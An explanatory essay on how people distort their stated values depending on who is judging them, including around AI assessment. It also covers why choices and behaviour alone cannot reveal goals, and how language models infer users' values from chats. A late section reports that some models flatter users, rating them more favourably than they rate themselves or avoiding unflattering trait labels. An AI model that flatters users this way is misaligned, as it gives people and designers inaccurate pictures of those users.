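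"Improvement" here means that more people admitted to something disreputable, or fewer claimed something admirable. This definition is risky because a confused respondent can miscount, and Wolter and Diekmann warn that indirect methods can count "innocent" respondents as "guilty". Bursztyn and colleagues knew of only two studies that had checked list experiments against individual records, and the direct question was more accurate in both. In one, on tax evasion by Ugandan firms, about 18% of the reports of evasion were false with a list, compared with 5% with a direct question.

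Individual records also show what share of the people with something to hide actually hide it, which can be very high. In the Ugandan study, 85% of the firms that had evaded tax denied it. In contrast, over five decades, Norwegians' answers about whether they had voted matched the official register 96% of the time.

The Ugandan figure is consistent with an average bias of a few points because the two numbers measure different things. If 10% of firms evade tax and 85% of those deny it, a survey will show an evasion rate of 1.5%. That is only 8.5 points too low, even though most evaders lied. A pollster cares mostly about the 8.5 points, but an assistant deciding whether to believe one user should care more about the 85%. For values, there is usually no official register to check the answers against.

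### When people expect an AI to judge them

Most people know that others approve of voting and disapprove of tax evasion, but a job applicant often has to guess what the assessor likes, and she may guess differently if the assessor is an AI. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) report 12 studies with 13,342 people. They found that people presented themselves as more analytical, and as less guided by intuition and feeling, when they expected an AI to assess them. They call this the AI assessment effect.

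In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college that would assess how they approached a task. On a seven-point scale, they rated their approach as more analytical when the assessor was an AI (6.00) than when it was a person (5.59), and as less intuitive (4.20 compared with 4.82). They also thought an AI would emphasize analytical qualities more than a person would.

Participants in Study 3 answered questions in two rounds at least four days apart, and 1,138 completed both. In the first round, some expected an AI to assess them, some expected a human, and some described themselves without being told of any assessment. Their average self-ratings as analytical were 5.85 for AI assessment, 5.60 for human assessment and 5.42 for no assessment. So expecting a human assessor raised self-ratings a little, and expecting an AI raised them more than twice as much. Participants who switched assessor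 between rounds rated themselves 6.00 on average for the AI and 5.52 for the human.

Such differences can affect who gets a job. If an employer accepted only people who rated themselves above 6, 27% of the participants would be selected under AI assessment but not under human assessment. The researchers chose this cut-off as an example, and other cut-offs gave similar patterns. The AI probably doesn't account for all of the 27%, because some people would cross any cut-off just by answering a little differently on another day.

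Goergen and colleagues treat the 5.42 as an approximation of how people actually approach tasks, but it is still a self-report. The participants knew researchers would read their answers, and some may sincerely think they are more logical than they are. The comparison therefore shows that people describe themselves differently for an AI, but not which description is accurate. If most people overrate their logic even when nobody is assessing them, all three averages are too high.

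In another study, 1,789 people ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. They knew the ranking would decide whether they could join a paid-research pool. Adding up the ranks of the four analytical attributes gives a score from 10 (most analytical) to 26 (least analytical). The median score was 16 when an algorithm would judge the ranking and 18 when a person would.

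People's beliefs about AI seem to cause the effect. When Goergen and colleagues asked some participants to write down how their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong, the median rose from 18 to 20, the same as for a human assessor. In a further study, they told participants that it was a mistake to think algorithms ignore emotion and intuition, and asked them to explain why. These participants presented themselves as even less analytical than those who expected a human. The instruction nearly told people what the algorithm would reward, but the result supports the explanation, since people adjusted to what they thought the assessor would reward. Having an AI assess candidates first and a human make the final decision reduced the effect but did not remove it.

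The evidence from real job markets is more limited. On Upwork, a website for freelancers, 278 people applied for one of two identical event-planning jobs. Those who expected an AI to assess them rated themselves 4.41 out of 7 for being analytical, compared with 4.02 for those who expected a human. However, the researchers could not guarantee that people were shown the advertisements at random. The effect also depends on what people believe about AI, so it could shrink or reverse as they get used to chatbots that respond to feelings.

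In an exploratory analysis from Study 3, people under AI assessment also rated ethical and social considerations as less important to how they approach tasks. If Maya thinks that scoring software ignores such considerations, she may leave sustainability out of her job application even though she cares about it. A system that learned about her from the application would then miss that value.

### Whether people are franker with a chatbot

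Software that isn't scoring anyone might have the opposite effect. A person may find it easier to admit something to a chatbot because it won't gossip or look shocked.

Some of the evidence for this comes from surveys that remove the interviewer. During Norway's 2019 local elections, researchers randomly assigned people to a telephone interview or a web form and checked their answers against the register. On the phone, 4.2% wrongly claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8% on the web. *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires*, a meta-analysis, found almost no difference between paper and computer questionnaires, with an overall effect of 0.01. The two results are consistent if the bias depends on whether a person is listening, because neither paper nor computer questionnaires involve a listener.

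But removing the interviewer doesn't always help. In an older study of social security fraud, reviewed by Bursztyn and colleagues, computer interviews missed even more of the fraud than face-to-face ones did. Someone who has cheated a benefits office has more to fear than an interviewer's disapproval, and may trust a computer's record-keeping less than a person's discretion.

A chatbot also differs from a web form in that it replies. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026), an AI interviewed 571 people in Germany about migration, by voice or typed chat. It told them that there were no right or wrong answers, and its instructions were to stay neutral and ask follow-up questions. Those who finished rated the interview at least as highly as a standard questionnaire, and their answers included reasons that the questionnaire had no boxes for. Such reasons help in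 learning about values, because two people can tick the same box when one has thought the matter through and the other is repeating what her family says. But the study compared voice with chat, not an AI with a human interviewer, so it can't show whether people were franker than they would have been with a person. The ratings don't show this either, because people can enjoy a conversation in which they say only respectable things.

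The chatbot's design probably matters too. Goergen and colleagues cite research on job interviews by Hung-Yue Suen and Kuo-En Hung, who found that AI interfaces could increase or decrease faking, depending on how much they seemed like a social presence and how transparent they were. Greater candour with chatbots is plausible, but the support here is indirect and mixed. A better test would randomly assign people to a chatbot or a human interviewer, ask both groups the same questions in the same words, and check the answers against records.

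### When to expect each effect

The AI assessment effect and greater candour with a chatbot can both be real, because they should occur in different circumstances. Blair and colleagues argue that people distort their answers only if four conditions all hold. They have in mind someone who might judge them, possibly themselves. They believe this judge can learn or guess their answer. They think they know which answer the judge would prefer. And they expect a different answer to have bad consequences for them, such as embarrassment or a fine.

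All four are likely to be true when Maya fills in her job application. She expects software to score it, thinks she knows which answers score well, and could lose the job. If she had no idea which answers score well, she couldn't tailor hers and would probably describe herself much as she would to anyone else. When she asks ChatGPT in private whether a green fund would cost her much, she may not expect to be judged and may have nothing to lose, so she will probably be franker than with a human adviser who might think her stingy.

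Small changes could reverse this. If she asks the same question on her employer's account and remembers that her employer can export the chats, she again has a reason to be careful, although the software is the same. And if she wants to think of herself as someone who puts the planet first, she may give a flattering answer even when she is alone.

The theory is easy to fit to results after the fact, because one can nearly always think of some judge the person might have had in mind. But it also makes testable predictions, such as that people will answer the same chatbot's questions about money more frankly when they believe that nobody else will see their answers and that nothing depends on them. An assistant could try this by telling Maya that it will use her answer only to compare funds and then forget it, though that might not be true if its memory is switched on.

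## Stated preferences, revealed preferences and the limits of both

If people adjust their answers to suit whoever is listening, one alternative is to ignore what they say and look at what they choose. Economists have used this idea since 1938, when Paul Samuelson introduced the concept of revealed preference. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices had left her better off.

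Suppose a shopper has $10, bread costs $1 a loaf and cheese costs $2 a piece. She buys six loaves and two pieces of cheese. She could have bought four loaves and three pieces of cheese for the same money, so we infer that she likes the first basket at least as much. Then bread rises to $1.75 and cheese falls to $1. Her old basket would now cost $12.50, so she spends her $10 on the four loaves and three pieces of cheese instead. We can infer from her purchases, without asking her, that the new prices have left her no better off and probably worse off.

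The inference works only if her choices are consistent. If she buys the other basket when she could still afford the old one, her preferences can explain both purchases only if she likes the two baskets equally. Economists call the rule against such reversals the weak axiom of revealed preference.

Samuelson hoped to define preferences by choices, without referring to the mind. Most economists did not go that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). One reason is that choices also depend on beliefs, as when Maya picks a fund that she wrongly thinks helps the climate. Another is that some preferences never show up in choices. Maya may wish that governments had acted on the climate thirty years ago, but nothing she could buy would reveal that wish.

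### Choosing something is not the same as benefiting from it

The economist Amartya Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, objected to treating people's choices as a measure of their welfare. People sometimes choose what they think is right even though they expect it to leave them worse off, which he called commitment. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) quotes his remark that a choice may reflect "a variety of considerations of which personal welfare may be just one". A nurse who stays an extra unpaid hour with a dying patient may go home exhausted and miserable. An observer could learn a lot about her values from that choice, but little about whether she enjoyed the evening.

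We therefore can't tie the word "preference" closely to both choice and welfare. If Maya pays a higher fee for the sake of the climate, she prefers the green fund in the sense that she chose it, but she may have a little less to live on when she retires. This is a serious problem for an economist who wants to measure welfare, but a smaller one for an assistant trying to learn Maya's values, because those include her commitments. The assistant would go wrong only if it assumed that whatever she chose must be good for her.

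### Five conditions in which choices mislead

In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences from normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. They name five conditions that make the two more likely to differ: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices that play out over time. Most of their evidence comes from retirement saving.

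When employees at four US companies had to sign up for the retirement plan, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after starting work. When the companies enrolled people automatically and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were members. The enrollment procedure can't have changed employees' interests that much, so for many of them membership mostly reflected the default.

Complexity puts people off choosing. In one study, participation in retirement plans fell by 1.5 to 2 percentage points for every ten funds added to the menu. When two firms let employees who had not joined enroll at one preset contribution rate and with one preset mix of investments, participation rose by 10 to 22 points, even though all the old options were still available.

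People also choose badly when they have had little chance to learn from experience. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as people who have had a card for at least four years. Few of them want to pay a $30 late fee; they just haven't got into the habit of paying on time. People saving for retirement get much less practice, since they will retire only once.

Marketing can persuade people to pay more for much the same thing. Funds that track the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, hold nearly identical investments, but the most expensive charge around ten times as much as the cheapest. Differences in customer service don't explain the range in fees.

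Choices over time can even reveal two opposite preferences in one person. Suppose that some task, such as sorting out a pension, costs 4 units of effort and brings a benefit of 6 a little later. The person gives full weight to whatever happens now and half weight to everything later. When she thinks about the task well in advance, both numbers are halved:

−4/2 + 6/2 = +1

So she plans to do it. When the day comes, the effort counts in full and only the benefit is halved:

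−4 + 6/2 = −1

So she puts it off. Her plan and her action reveal conflicting preferences, and we need a further reason to treat one of them as real.

Maya's pension meets all five conditions. Her employer may have put her in its standard fund, and if she has never changed it, an assistant can learn almost nothing about her values from her holding. To change it she would have to compare many funds with similar names, some of them heavily advertised, and wait decades for the result. Her holding may just show that she is busy, even though it seemed like a good place to look for her sincere values because hardly anyone will see the choice. If the assistant puts a green fund at the top of a list and Maya accepts, it may also record its own suggestion as her preference.

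Beshears and colleagues suggest that economists combine several kinds of evidence, such as decisions that people have to make actively, choices by people with long experience or expertise, and what people say about themselves. At one company, two-thirds of the employees who answered a survey said that they were saving too little. A third of those planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. Some may only have been saying what sounded prudent, but an economist who looked only at their contributions would have missed that many were unhappy with how much they were saving.

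Asking people how confident they are can also help. People who chose cheap index funds were more confident in their choice than people who chose expensive ones. If Maya said she had picked her fund more or less at random, her assistant would know not to infer much from her choice.

### Choices made in front of an audience

Beshears and colleagues also point out that people can send signals through behaviour as well as speech. A choice that other people will see is also a display, as it probably was for the Princeton students who worked harder for charity in public.

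The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a dinner guest called Erna who would like an apple. If the apple is the last piece of fruit in the basket, she politely takes nothing, but if there is also an orange, she takes the apple. This violates a standard consistency condition, because adding an orange she doesn't want shouldn't make an apple better than nothing. Her choices make sense, though, because she doesn't want to be the guest who took the last piece of fruit. Someone who only saw her take nothing would conclude that she didn't want an apple, while her sister, who heard her complain on the way home, would know that she did.

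Private words can be better evidence of a person's values than public actions, so behaviour is not automatically more sincere than speech. Spending a lot of money does not prove that a choice is sincere either, since people will pay a lot for a good reputation. A homeowner who cares about the climate might buy solar panels or insulate her loft. Her neighbours can see the panels from the street, so an assistant that read her bank records should learn more about her values from the insulation, although insulation also cuts her heating bills.

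### What Twitter's ranking assumed and what users said they wanted

Social media companies rely heavily on revealed preferences. In April 2023 Twitter, now called X, ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether the user would reply to a tweet, retweet it or linger on it for at least two minutes. Twitter had found in randomised experiments that people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than with a feed that showed the newest tweets first. If time spent shows what people want, they preferred the ranked feed.

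For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 US Twitter users, whom they recruited through an online work platform in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person and covered the page so that nobody could read them early. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

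Overall, readers rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the tweets in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's political tweets. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Readers felt somewhat worse about those opponents afterwards.

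The study didn't record what the participants clicked. The contrast is between their ratings and Twitter's earlier finding about time spent, so we can't tell whether the people who disliked the angry tweets were the ones who lingered on them. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats.

Both measures also involve audiences. Twitter's engagement score combined public acts, such as retweeting, with private ones, such as lingering on a post. A user might retweet an angry post to show friends which side she is on, even if she would rather not read such things. Somebody who enjoys political fights may be reluctant to say so to researchers in a survey. The gap between the two measures may therefore reflect how people want to be seen, as well as the difference between what they do on impulse and what they truly value.

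Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what users said they wanted. Each tweet scored 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, and the feed kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the user's opponents. The new feed also contained less hostility towards the user's own side, but about as much towards the other side as the algorithm's feed did. Following people's stated wishes may therefore give them a calmer feed that challenges them less.

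This drawback may not be inevitable. There were only about twenty tweets to choose from, so there may have been few polite ones from the other side. When the researchers broke ties between tweets with equal scores by favouring those less hostile towards opponents, they greatly reduced the hostile content without showing users more of their own side. But this added an aim that the users had not asked for. Northwestern University (2026) described a later experiment with a similar approach, in which a feed gave less prominence to extremely frequent posters and made toxic posts less likely to appear. People saw less toxic content and still enjoyed the platform, which suggests that they wouldn't miss at least some of the toxic posts in ordinary feeds.

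### Why behaviour alone can't reveal goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even an AI that knew what a person would do in every possible situation couldn't work out what she wants without making further assumptions. An assistant therefore can't solve the problem just by observing more of its user's behavior.

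They describe a person using two components. Her reward function, *R*, gives a number to every action in every situation and so represents her goals. Her planner, *p*, turns goals into behaviour and includes all her skills, biases and mistakes. Together they produce her behaviour, *π*:

*p*(*R*) = *π*

The AI observes the behaviour *π* and has to infer the planner *p* and the goals *R* that produced it. Any goals are compatible with any behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the goals are. The task is a bit like being told that two numbers add up to ten and having to say what they are.

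An AI that guesses wrong could do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result about AI systems that receive corrupted information about their goals. Whatever the AI does, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some possible set of goals.

Choosing the simplest of these explanations, as the principle called Occam's razor recommends, would not rule out the silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it, and some very silly explanations are extremely simple by this measure. One is that the person has no goals and just behaves as she does. Another is that her only goal at every moment is to do exactly what she is doing, so she always succeeds. A third is that she wants to avoid doing whatever she does, and always fails.

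Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of her behaviour, which any complete explanation has to produce anyway. A sensible explanation needs much more, because it also has to specify what she wants and how strongly each of her biases affects her. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for various goods, and the influence seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of someone's preferences would have to include such details.

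Even if the AI somehow found the sensible explanation, there would be another of about the same length, in which the person's goals are reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever goals it receives. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is identical. Simplicity therefore gives the AI no reason to prefer "she wants to be healthy and is fairly good at it" to "she wants to be ill and is fairly bad at it".

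The results on simplicity hold only for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue but don't prove that sensible explanations are more complex than the silly ones. But the first result, that behaviour fits any goals at all, doesn't depend on either point.

People nevertheless work out one another's goals every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which don't come from observation alone. One might be that someone who cries out in pain wants the pain to stop. An AI needs such assumptions too, even if it listens to what people say, because speech is also behaviour and the AI would still have to assume something about how people's words relate to their goals.

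### Telling a value from an image motive

In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand that only four tens would beat. Bob probably doesn't have them, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so the hand ends and the better cards win. She may want Bob's money and be relying on the odds that he doesn't have the tens. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and be taking his confidence as a sign that he does have them. Either goal explains why she called, even though the two are exact opposites.

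The same difficulty arises with values and image motives. Suppose three savers can choose between a standard fund and a green fund with a higher annual fee.

| Saver | Worth of the green fund to her in itself | Worth of being seen to choose it | Highest extra fee she pays when colleagues can see | Highest extra fee she pays when nobody can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $120 | $0 | $120 | $120 |
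| Beth | $60 | $60 | $120 | $60 |
| Cara | $0 | $120 | $120 | $0 |

The three women behave identically at every fee when their colleagues can see, so an assistant could not tell from those choices which of them cares about the climate, however many it observed. When the choice is private, only Ana pays an extra fee of $80, but both Ana and Beth pay one of $40.

There are still two explanations of Cara's choices, and both predict everything in the table. She may care only about her reputation. Or she may care about the climate as much as Ana does but never think of it when she is alone with a pension form, so that her private choices are lapses. If we define a sincere value as one that guides a person's unseen choices, we are deciding to count Cara as insincere rather than discovering it by watching her.

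An assistant could try reminding her about the climate just before she makes a private choice. If she then pays, forgetfulness becomes a better explanation. But the reminder may also have made her feel watched by the assistant, so this test needs an assumption too. At some point we have to accept an assumption because it is plausible, as we do with our friends.

### How far each piece of evidence should move an assistant

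With some assumptions, an assistant can learn quite a lot from what Maya does. To calculate how much, we can use Bayes' rule, which multiplies the initial odds that she sincerely values protecting nature by how much more likely the evidence is if she is sincere than if she is not. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose the assistant starts with even odds that Maya is sincere. She then praises a green fund in a post for her colleagues. She would do this with probability 0.9 if she is sincere and 0.8 if she isn't, because praising the fund requires no sacrifice and her colleagues approve of it. The odds that she is sincere become 0.9/0.8, or 1.125 to 1, so the post raises the probability only from 50% to 53%.

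Next she has to decide whether to pay extra for the fund. When she thinks nobody will know, she pays with probability 0.6 if she is sincere and 0.1 if she isn't. Some sincere people can't afford it or doubt that the fund works, and some insincere people pay by mistake. Paying multiplies the odds that she is sincere by six, to 6.75 to 1.

| What Maya does after praising the fund | Probability if sincere | Probability if not | Chance that she is sincere |
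|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | – | – | 53% |
| Pays extra in private | 0.6 | 0.1 | 87% |
| Declines in private | 0.4 | 0.9 | 33% |
| Pays extra, expecting others to see | 0.6 | 0.5 | 57% |
| Declines, expecting others to see | 0.4 | 0.5 | 47% |

The payment and the fund are the same in the second and fourth rows. Only Maya's belief about who will see the payment differs, and that accounts for the difference between 87% and 57%. The assistant therefore has to know what she believed at the time. If she linked her pension account to ChatGPT last month and would be embarrassed for it to see a fund full of oil companies, the fourth row may be the right one even though no human will look.

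The result also depends on the assistant's starting estimate. If it began by thinking that only one in five people who talk like Maya is sincere, the post and the private payment together would raise the probability that she is sincere to 63%, not 87%.

Maya's green remarks also add very little evidence after the first, because someone who praises green funds to please her colleagues will probably do so every time. If Maya wrote ten posts and the assistant multiplied the odds by 1.125 for each, it would reach 76%, which is too high. An assistant with a long memory of a user's conversations is especially likely to make this mistake, because it may have hundreds of such remarks and only one or two private choices in which the user gave something up.

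The size of the fee also affects whether the assistant learns more from Maya paying or refusing. Suppose the extra fee were $1 a year, and she would pay it in private with probability 0.95 if she is sincere and 0.7 if she isn't. Paying would raise the probability that she is sincere from 53% to only 60%, but refusing would lower it to 16%, since hardly any sincere person would refuse. If the fee were $2,000 and the probabilities were 0.05 and 0.005, paying would raise the figure to 92%, while refusing would lower it only to 52%, because nearly everybody would refuse. So an assistant shouldn't think Maya less sincere because she turned down something very expensive.

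Maya may pay privately for a fund she believes is effective because she wants to reduce emissions, or because she wants to feel like someone who does. Her response to learning that the fund has no effect on emissions would help to separate these motives. She should lose interest in it if she wants results, but she may keep paying, and avoid reading more on the subject, if she mainly wants the feeling. Institutions also sometimes act differently when their actions matter. For example, some investment funds vote one way at shareholder meetings when the result is safe and another way when their votes could decide it.

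The most useful evidence comes from comparing similar choices that differ in who will see them, what the person gives up or what the choice achieves. An assistant can learn more from two purchases, one made in front of colleagues and one made alone, than from fifty made in front of colleagues. This works less well once people know that software is learning from their choices, because they may start to choose with the software in mind.

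### Detecting lies about values

Armstrong's *Using lying to detect human values* suggested a different way to learn people's values. Researchers would train an AI to detect lies about facts and then give it a large collection of statements about morals, values and preferences. If the AI classified someone's statement of a value as a lie, that would be evidence that she didn't hold it.

The proposal depends on a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann said was necessary, namely that lying about values resembles lying about facts. Armstrong believes this because people have a model of their own values, so their values feel like facts to them. Someone who claims a value she knows she lacks may therefore hesitate or grimace just as she would if she lied about where she was last night.

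This approach is attractive because factual claims provide training examples. A researcher can check where somebody was last night, but has no comparable record of whether she values nature. The lack of such a record is also a weakness, because a detector could work very well on facts without anyone knowing whether it worked on values. Researchers could partly check this by testing whether the people it flagged as insincere were less likely than others to make sacrifices for their professed values in private. An assistant that reads only typed messages would also miss the facial expressions and pauses that gave Armstrong the idea.

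A reader of the proposal raised a more basic objection, that people who claim values they obviously lack are often not lying. They believe that they are kind or that they love animals, and they don't notice when they act otherwise. This is self-deceptive enhancement, and a lie detector should not flag it, so the manager who praised candour and punished it would pass.

Suppose that 100 people say they value sustainability. Sixty do, 30 believe they do but don't act on it when no one is watching, and 10 are lying. A lie detector catches 80% of the liars and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, so it flags 8 liars, 6 sincere people and 3 who are deceiving themselves. Of the 83 who pass, 54 (65%) are sincere, compared with 60% of the original group. Even a perfect detector would raise the figure only to 67%, because all 30 self-deceived people would still pass. A detector would be more useful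 where most false claims are deliberate, as they may be in job applications.

Another reader suggested that the wording of the claims was part of the problem. "I value animals" conveys almost no information, while "I value animals more than economic growth" at least rules something out. An assistant could follow this advice without having to detect lies. When Maya says that sustainability matters to her, it could ask whether she would pay $100 more a year in fees for it. She might still flatter herself in her answer, but her next choice of fund could prove it wrong.

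## What AI systems now infer about users' values

Maya's assistant can form a view of her values without asking, because people reveal a lot in ordinary conversation. Researchers have no records of people's values to check such views against, so they use substitutes such as questionnaires, invented users and people's own judgments of what an AI wrote about them.

### What a month of chat reveals

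Yun and colleagues asked 20 people in their twenties to chat for about a month with Day, a bot that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Its instructions were to act like a good friend and did not mention values. Participants sent an average of 159 messages each, on topics from gaming to burnout. They also completed a standard questionnaire covering 19 values, with three descriptions of people who hold each value. For each description, such as a person who thinks it is important to care for nature, participants rated how similar they were from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). An AI model then read the chats and predicted each person's answers.

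The predictions matched exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. But two sets of random answers on a six-point scale would be within one point of each other 44% of the time, and a model could beat that just by predicting a 5 for any value that nearly everybody rates highly. The statistic weighted kappa corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, given how often each answer occurs.

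| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humility | 28.6% | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 46.0% | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Protecting nature | 36.5% | 69.8% | 0.26 |
| Power through wealth | 22.2% | 49.2% | 0.11 |
| Face (security and power through one's image) | 19.0% | 50.8% | 0.07 |
| Freedom to develop one's own ideas | 38.1% | 74.6% | 0.01 |

For the last value in the table, the model's estimates were close three-quarters of the time, but it was hardly better than chance at telling who cared about that value more. It did somewhat better on protecting nature, the value most relevant to Maya.

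The model made some errors by treating silence as indifference. One man rated living in a secure and stable country at 5, but the model predicted 2 because he had never brought the subject up. He began to agree when he read this explanation, though he may just have had no reason to discuss national security with a chatbot. Another man rated caring for nature at 6 and the model predicted 2, although he thought his remarks about meditation should have counted. The model also made too much of small details, such as when it cited one participant's cheap kebab lunch as evidence that he didn't care about being wealthy.

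The model did badly on face, the value closest to an image motive. One woman had told Day that she lived as if she were embarrassed to exist, so the model predicted that she would rate the importance of never being shamed as a 6. She rated it a 3 and said she didn't really care what other people thought of her. Yun and colleagues attribute such errors to the model confusing private shame with concern for one's public image. But some of the error may come from the questionnaire, since people who care a lot about their image may not like to admit it.

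The comparison cannot show whether the model has learned sincere values or displayed ones. The researchers told participants to answer as the people they were, not the people they would like to be, but had no way to check whether they did. Suppose that Maya talks warmly about nature to Day and then gives nature a 6 on the questionnaire. If the model predicts a 6, the prediction counts as a success, whether or not she would pay more for a green fund.

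The comparison can also count a good inference as an error. One participant gave caring for nature a 5, and the model predicted 2. She insisted that she cared a lot but admitted that she wasn't doing much about it. If caring for nature did not guide her choices, the model's 2 may have been closer to the truth than her 5. The 2 may also have been a lucky guess, because the model had no record of her conduct beyond what she chose to tell a chatbot.

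When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 preferred the one from their own questionnaire and 5 preferred the AI's. One of the five realised she had misread some of the questions. Another said Koreans like her tend to choose answers in the middle. These are weaknesses of questionnaires, but a person may also prefer a chart because it is more flattering. A better test would compare an AI's predictions with private choices that require people to give something up.

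### The value or the style that comes with it

An assistant can also learn the wrong lesson from honest choices if a value usually comes with some superficial feature. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by pairing values with superficial features and then swapping the pairs. Each test showed a language model 5, 20 or 40 choices that an invented user had made between two AI tools. For example, the user might always prefer a tool that avoided harm and used formal language to one that put justice first and used informal language. The model then had to predict whether the same user would choose a tool that avoided harm but used informal language or one that put justice first but used formal language.

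Across nine models, predictions followed the underlying value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Every model scored below 50%, and the larger ones did slightly worse than the smaller ones. Forty examples helped no more than five. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25%, apparently because the superficial features kept coming up in the reasoning. Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the rate only to 33%.

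Something similar could happen to Maya. Suppose that every fund she has chosen had low emissions and the word "sustainable" in its name. Now she can choose between a plainly named fund with low emissions and a "sustainable" fund full of oil companies. An assistant that had learned to look for the label would recommend the second. This would fail Maya, because the assistant would have learned how her value usually looks to other people instead of the value itself. The same recommendation might be right for Cara, the saver who cares only about what her colleagues can see.

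The analogy isn't perfect, because a taste for formal language is not a display for an audience. The test is also a bit unfair. The earlier choices fit either explanation equally well, so we can't say that a model that went by the style made a mistake. This is a small instance of a problem that Armstrong and Mindermann proved to be general. People might also go by the style. In one check on the materials, people predicted the choice that fitted the value 91% of the time, but the researchers had told them what the value was. The 33% is harder to excuse, because those models had been told to look for a value.

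The newest of the nine models Ashkinaze and colleagues tested dates from April 2025, so we can't tell from their results how the assistants of late 2026 would perform. They released their materials so that others could test later models.

One of the nine, GPT-4o-mini, did very well on a related task. *PACIFIC* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave models five statements of preference that all reflected one personality trait, such as being outgoing, and asked them to predict which of four options the same user would choose in a different area of life. GPT-4o-mini was right 97.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99.25%, compared with 25% for guessing. No superficial feature conflicted with the trait in this test, so GPT-4o-mini may be able to recognise the trait behind a person's choices but still go by style when the two conflict. The scores are probably too high, however, because Gemini 2.5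 Pro wrote the questions and GPT-4o-mini helped to select them.

Real users don't supply five statements that all reflect the same trait. When the statements reflected a mixture of traits, Gemini's accuracy fell to 61.5%, and giving it 25 statements instead of 5 didn't help (59.5%). So an assistant that remembers more about its user may not understand them any better, unless it can find the relevant parts of what it remembers.

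Searches of a long history usually look for remarks on the same topic as the new question. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a small model given statements found this way was right only 30% of the time. When they trained the search to find statements that reflected the same trait, whatever the topic, accuracy rose to 43%. If Maya asks about pension funds, a search by topic will probably return her post about green investing. It may miss the two days she spent on trains to avoid a flight, which she mentioned only because she wanted a novel to read on the way.

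### A second bias, from the model

The models that interpret people's answers may have their own social desirability bias. Zhao and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, to identify the personality trait behind each of 200 statements of preference. It was always right when the statement reflected a high level of a trait, such as a love of novelty. When the statement reflected a low level, such as a preference for routine, it was right between 0% and 40% of the time, depending on the trait, and about 9% of the time on average.

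The model did much better, at 86%, when it classified the options in a multiple-choice question instead of something a user had said. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to social desirability bias. Saying someone has little openness to experience sounds like a criticism, and training on human ratings may have taught models to avoid criticising users.

The results for neuroticism, or proneness to anxiety, don't fit this explanation. The model always recognised high neuroticism, which is hardly flattering, but it recognised calm people only 40% of the time, although calmness is a flattering trait. Perhaps the model just tended to answer "high". The researchers report this result only for one small model and invented statements, and they did not test their explanation against this alternative.

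A study of real people found a similar pattern. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, Shang, Cutrell and Marshall (2026) had OpenAI's o1 model rate 20 employees of one organisation on 92 statements about how they communicate, such as "I like to talk a lot", based on 90 days of their meeting transcripts and chats. The employees rated themselves on the same five-point scale. The model rated them 1.69 points higher than they rated themselves for being precise and 0.99 higher for being expressive, but 0.40 lower for verbal aggression and 0.47 lower for manipulating others' impressions of them.

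These profiles were more favourable than the employees' self-portraits, possibly for reasons other than flattery. People tidy up their messages at work, so they look more precise there than they feel. The software also gave a low rating whenever it found no example of a behaviour, which made people look better on unpleasant traits. And some employees decided on reflection that they had been too hard on themselves.

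If models lean towards approved answers, their errors will add to users' exaggeration. Suppose that 50 out of 100 users sincerely value protecting nature and another 20 only say that they do. An assistant that believed everybody would count 70. If it also interpreted vague remarks by 10 of the remaining 30 as signs of concern, it would count 80. Its designers could subtract 20 to correct for the exaggeration, and the count would still be 10 too high.

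### People who read their own profiles

Shang and colleagues then let the employees review their profiles, with examples from their own messages beside each rating. The study covers 411 of these reviews. The employee agreed with the AI from the start in 141, rejected its rating in 142, switched to its rating in 31, and chose something in between in 42. (Elsewhere the paper lists 99 compromises.) The remaining 55 had no clear outcome.

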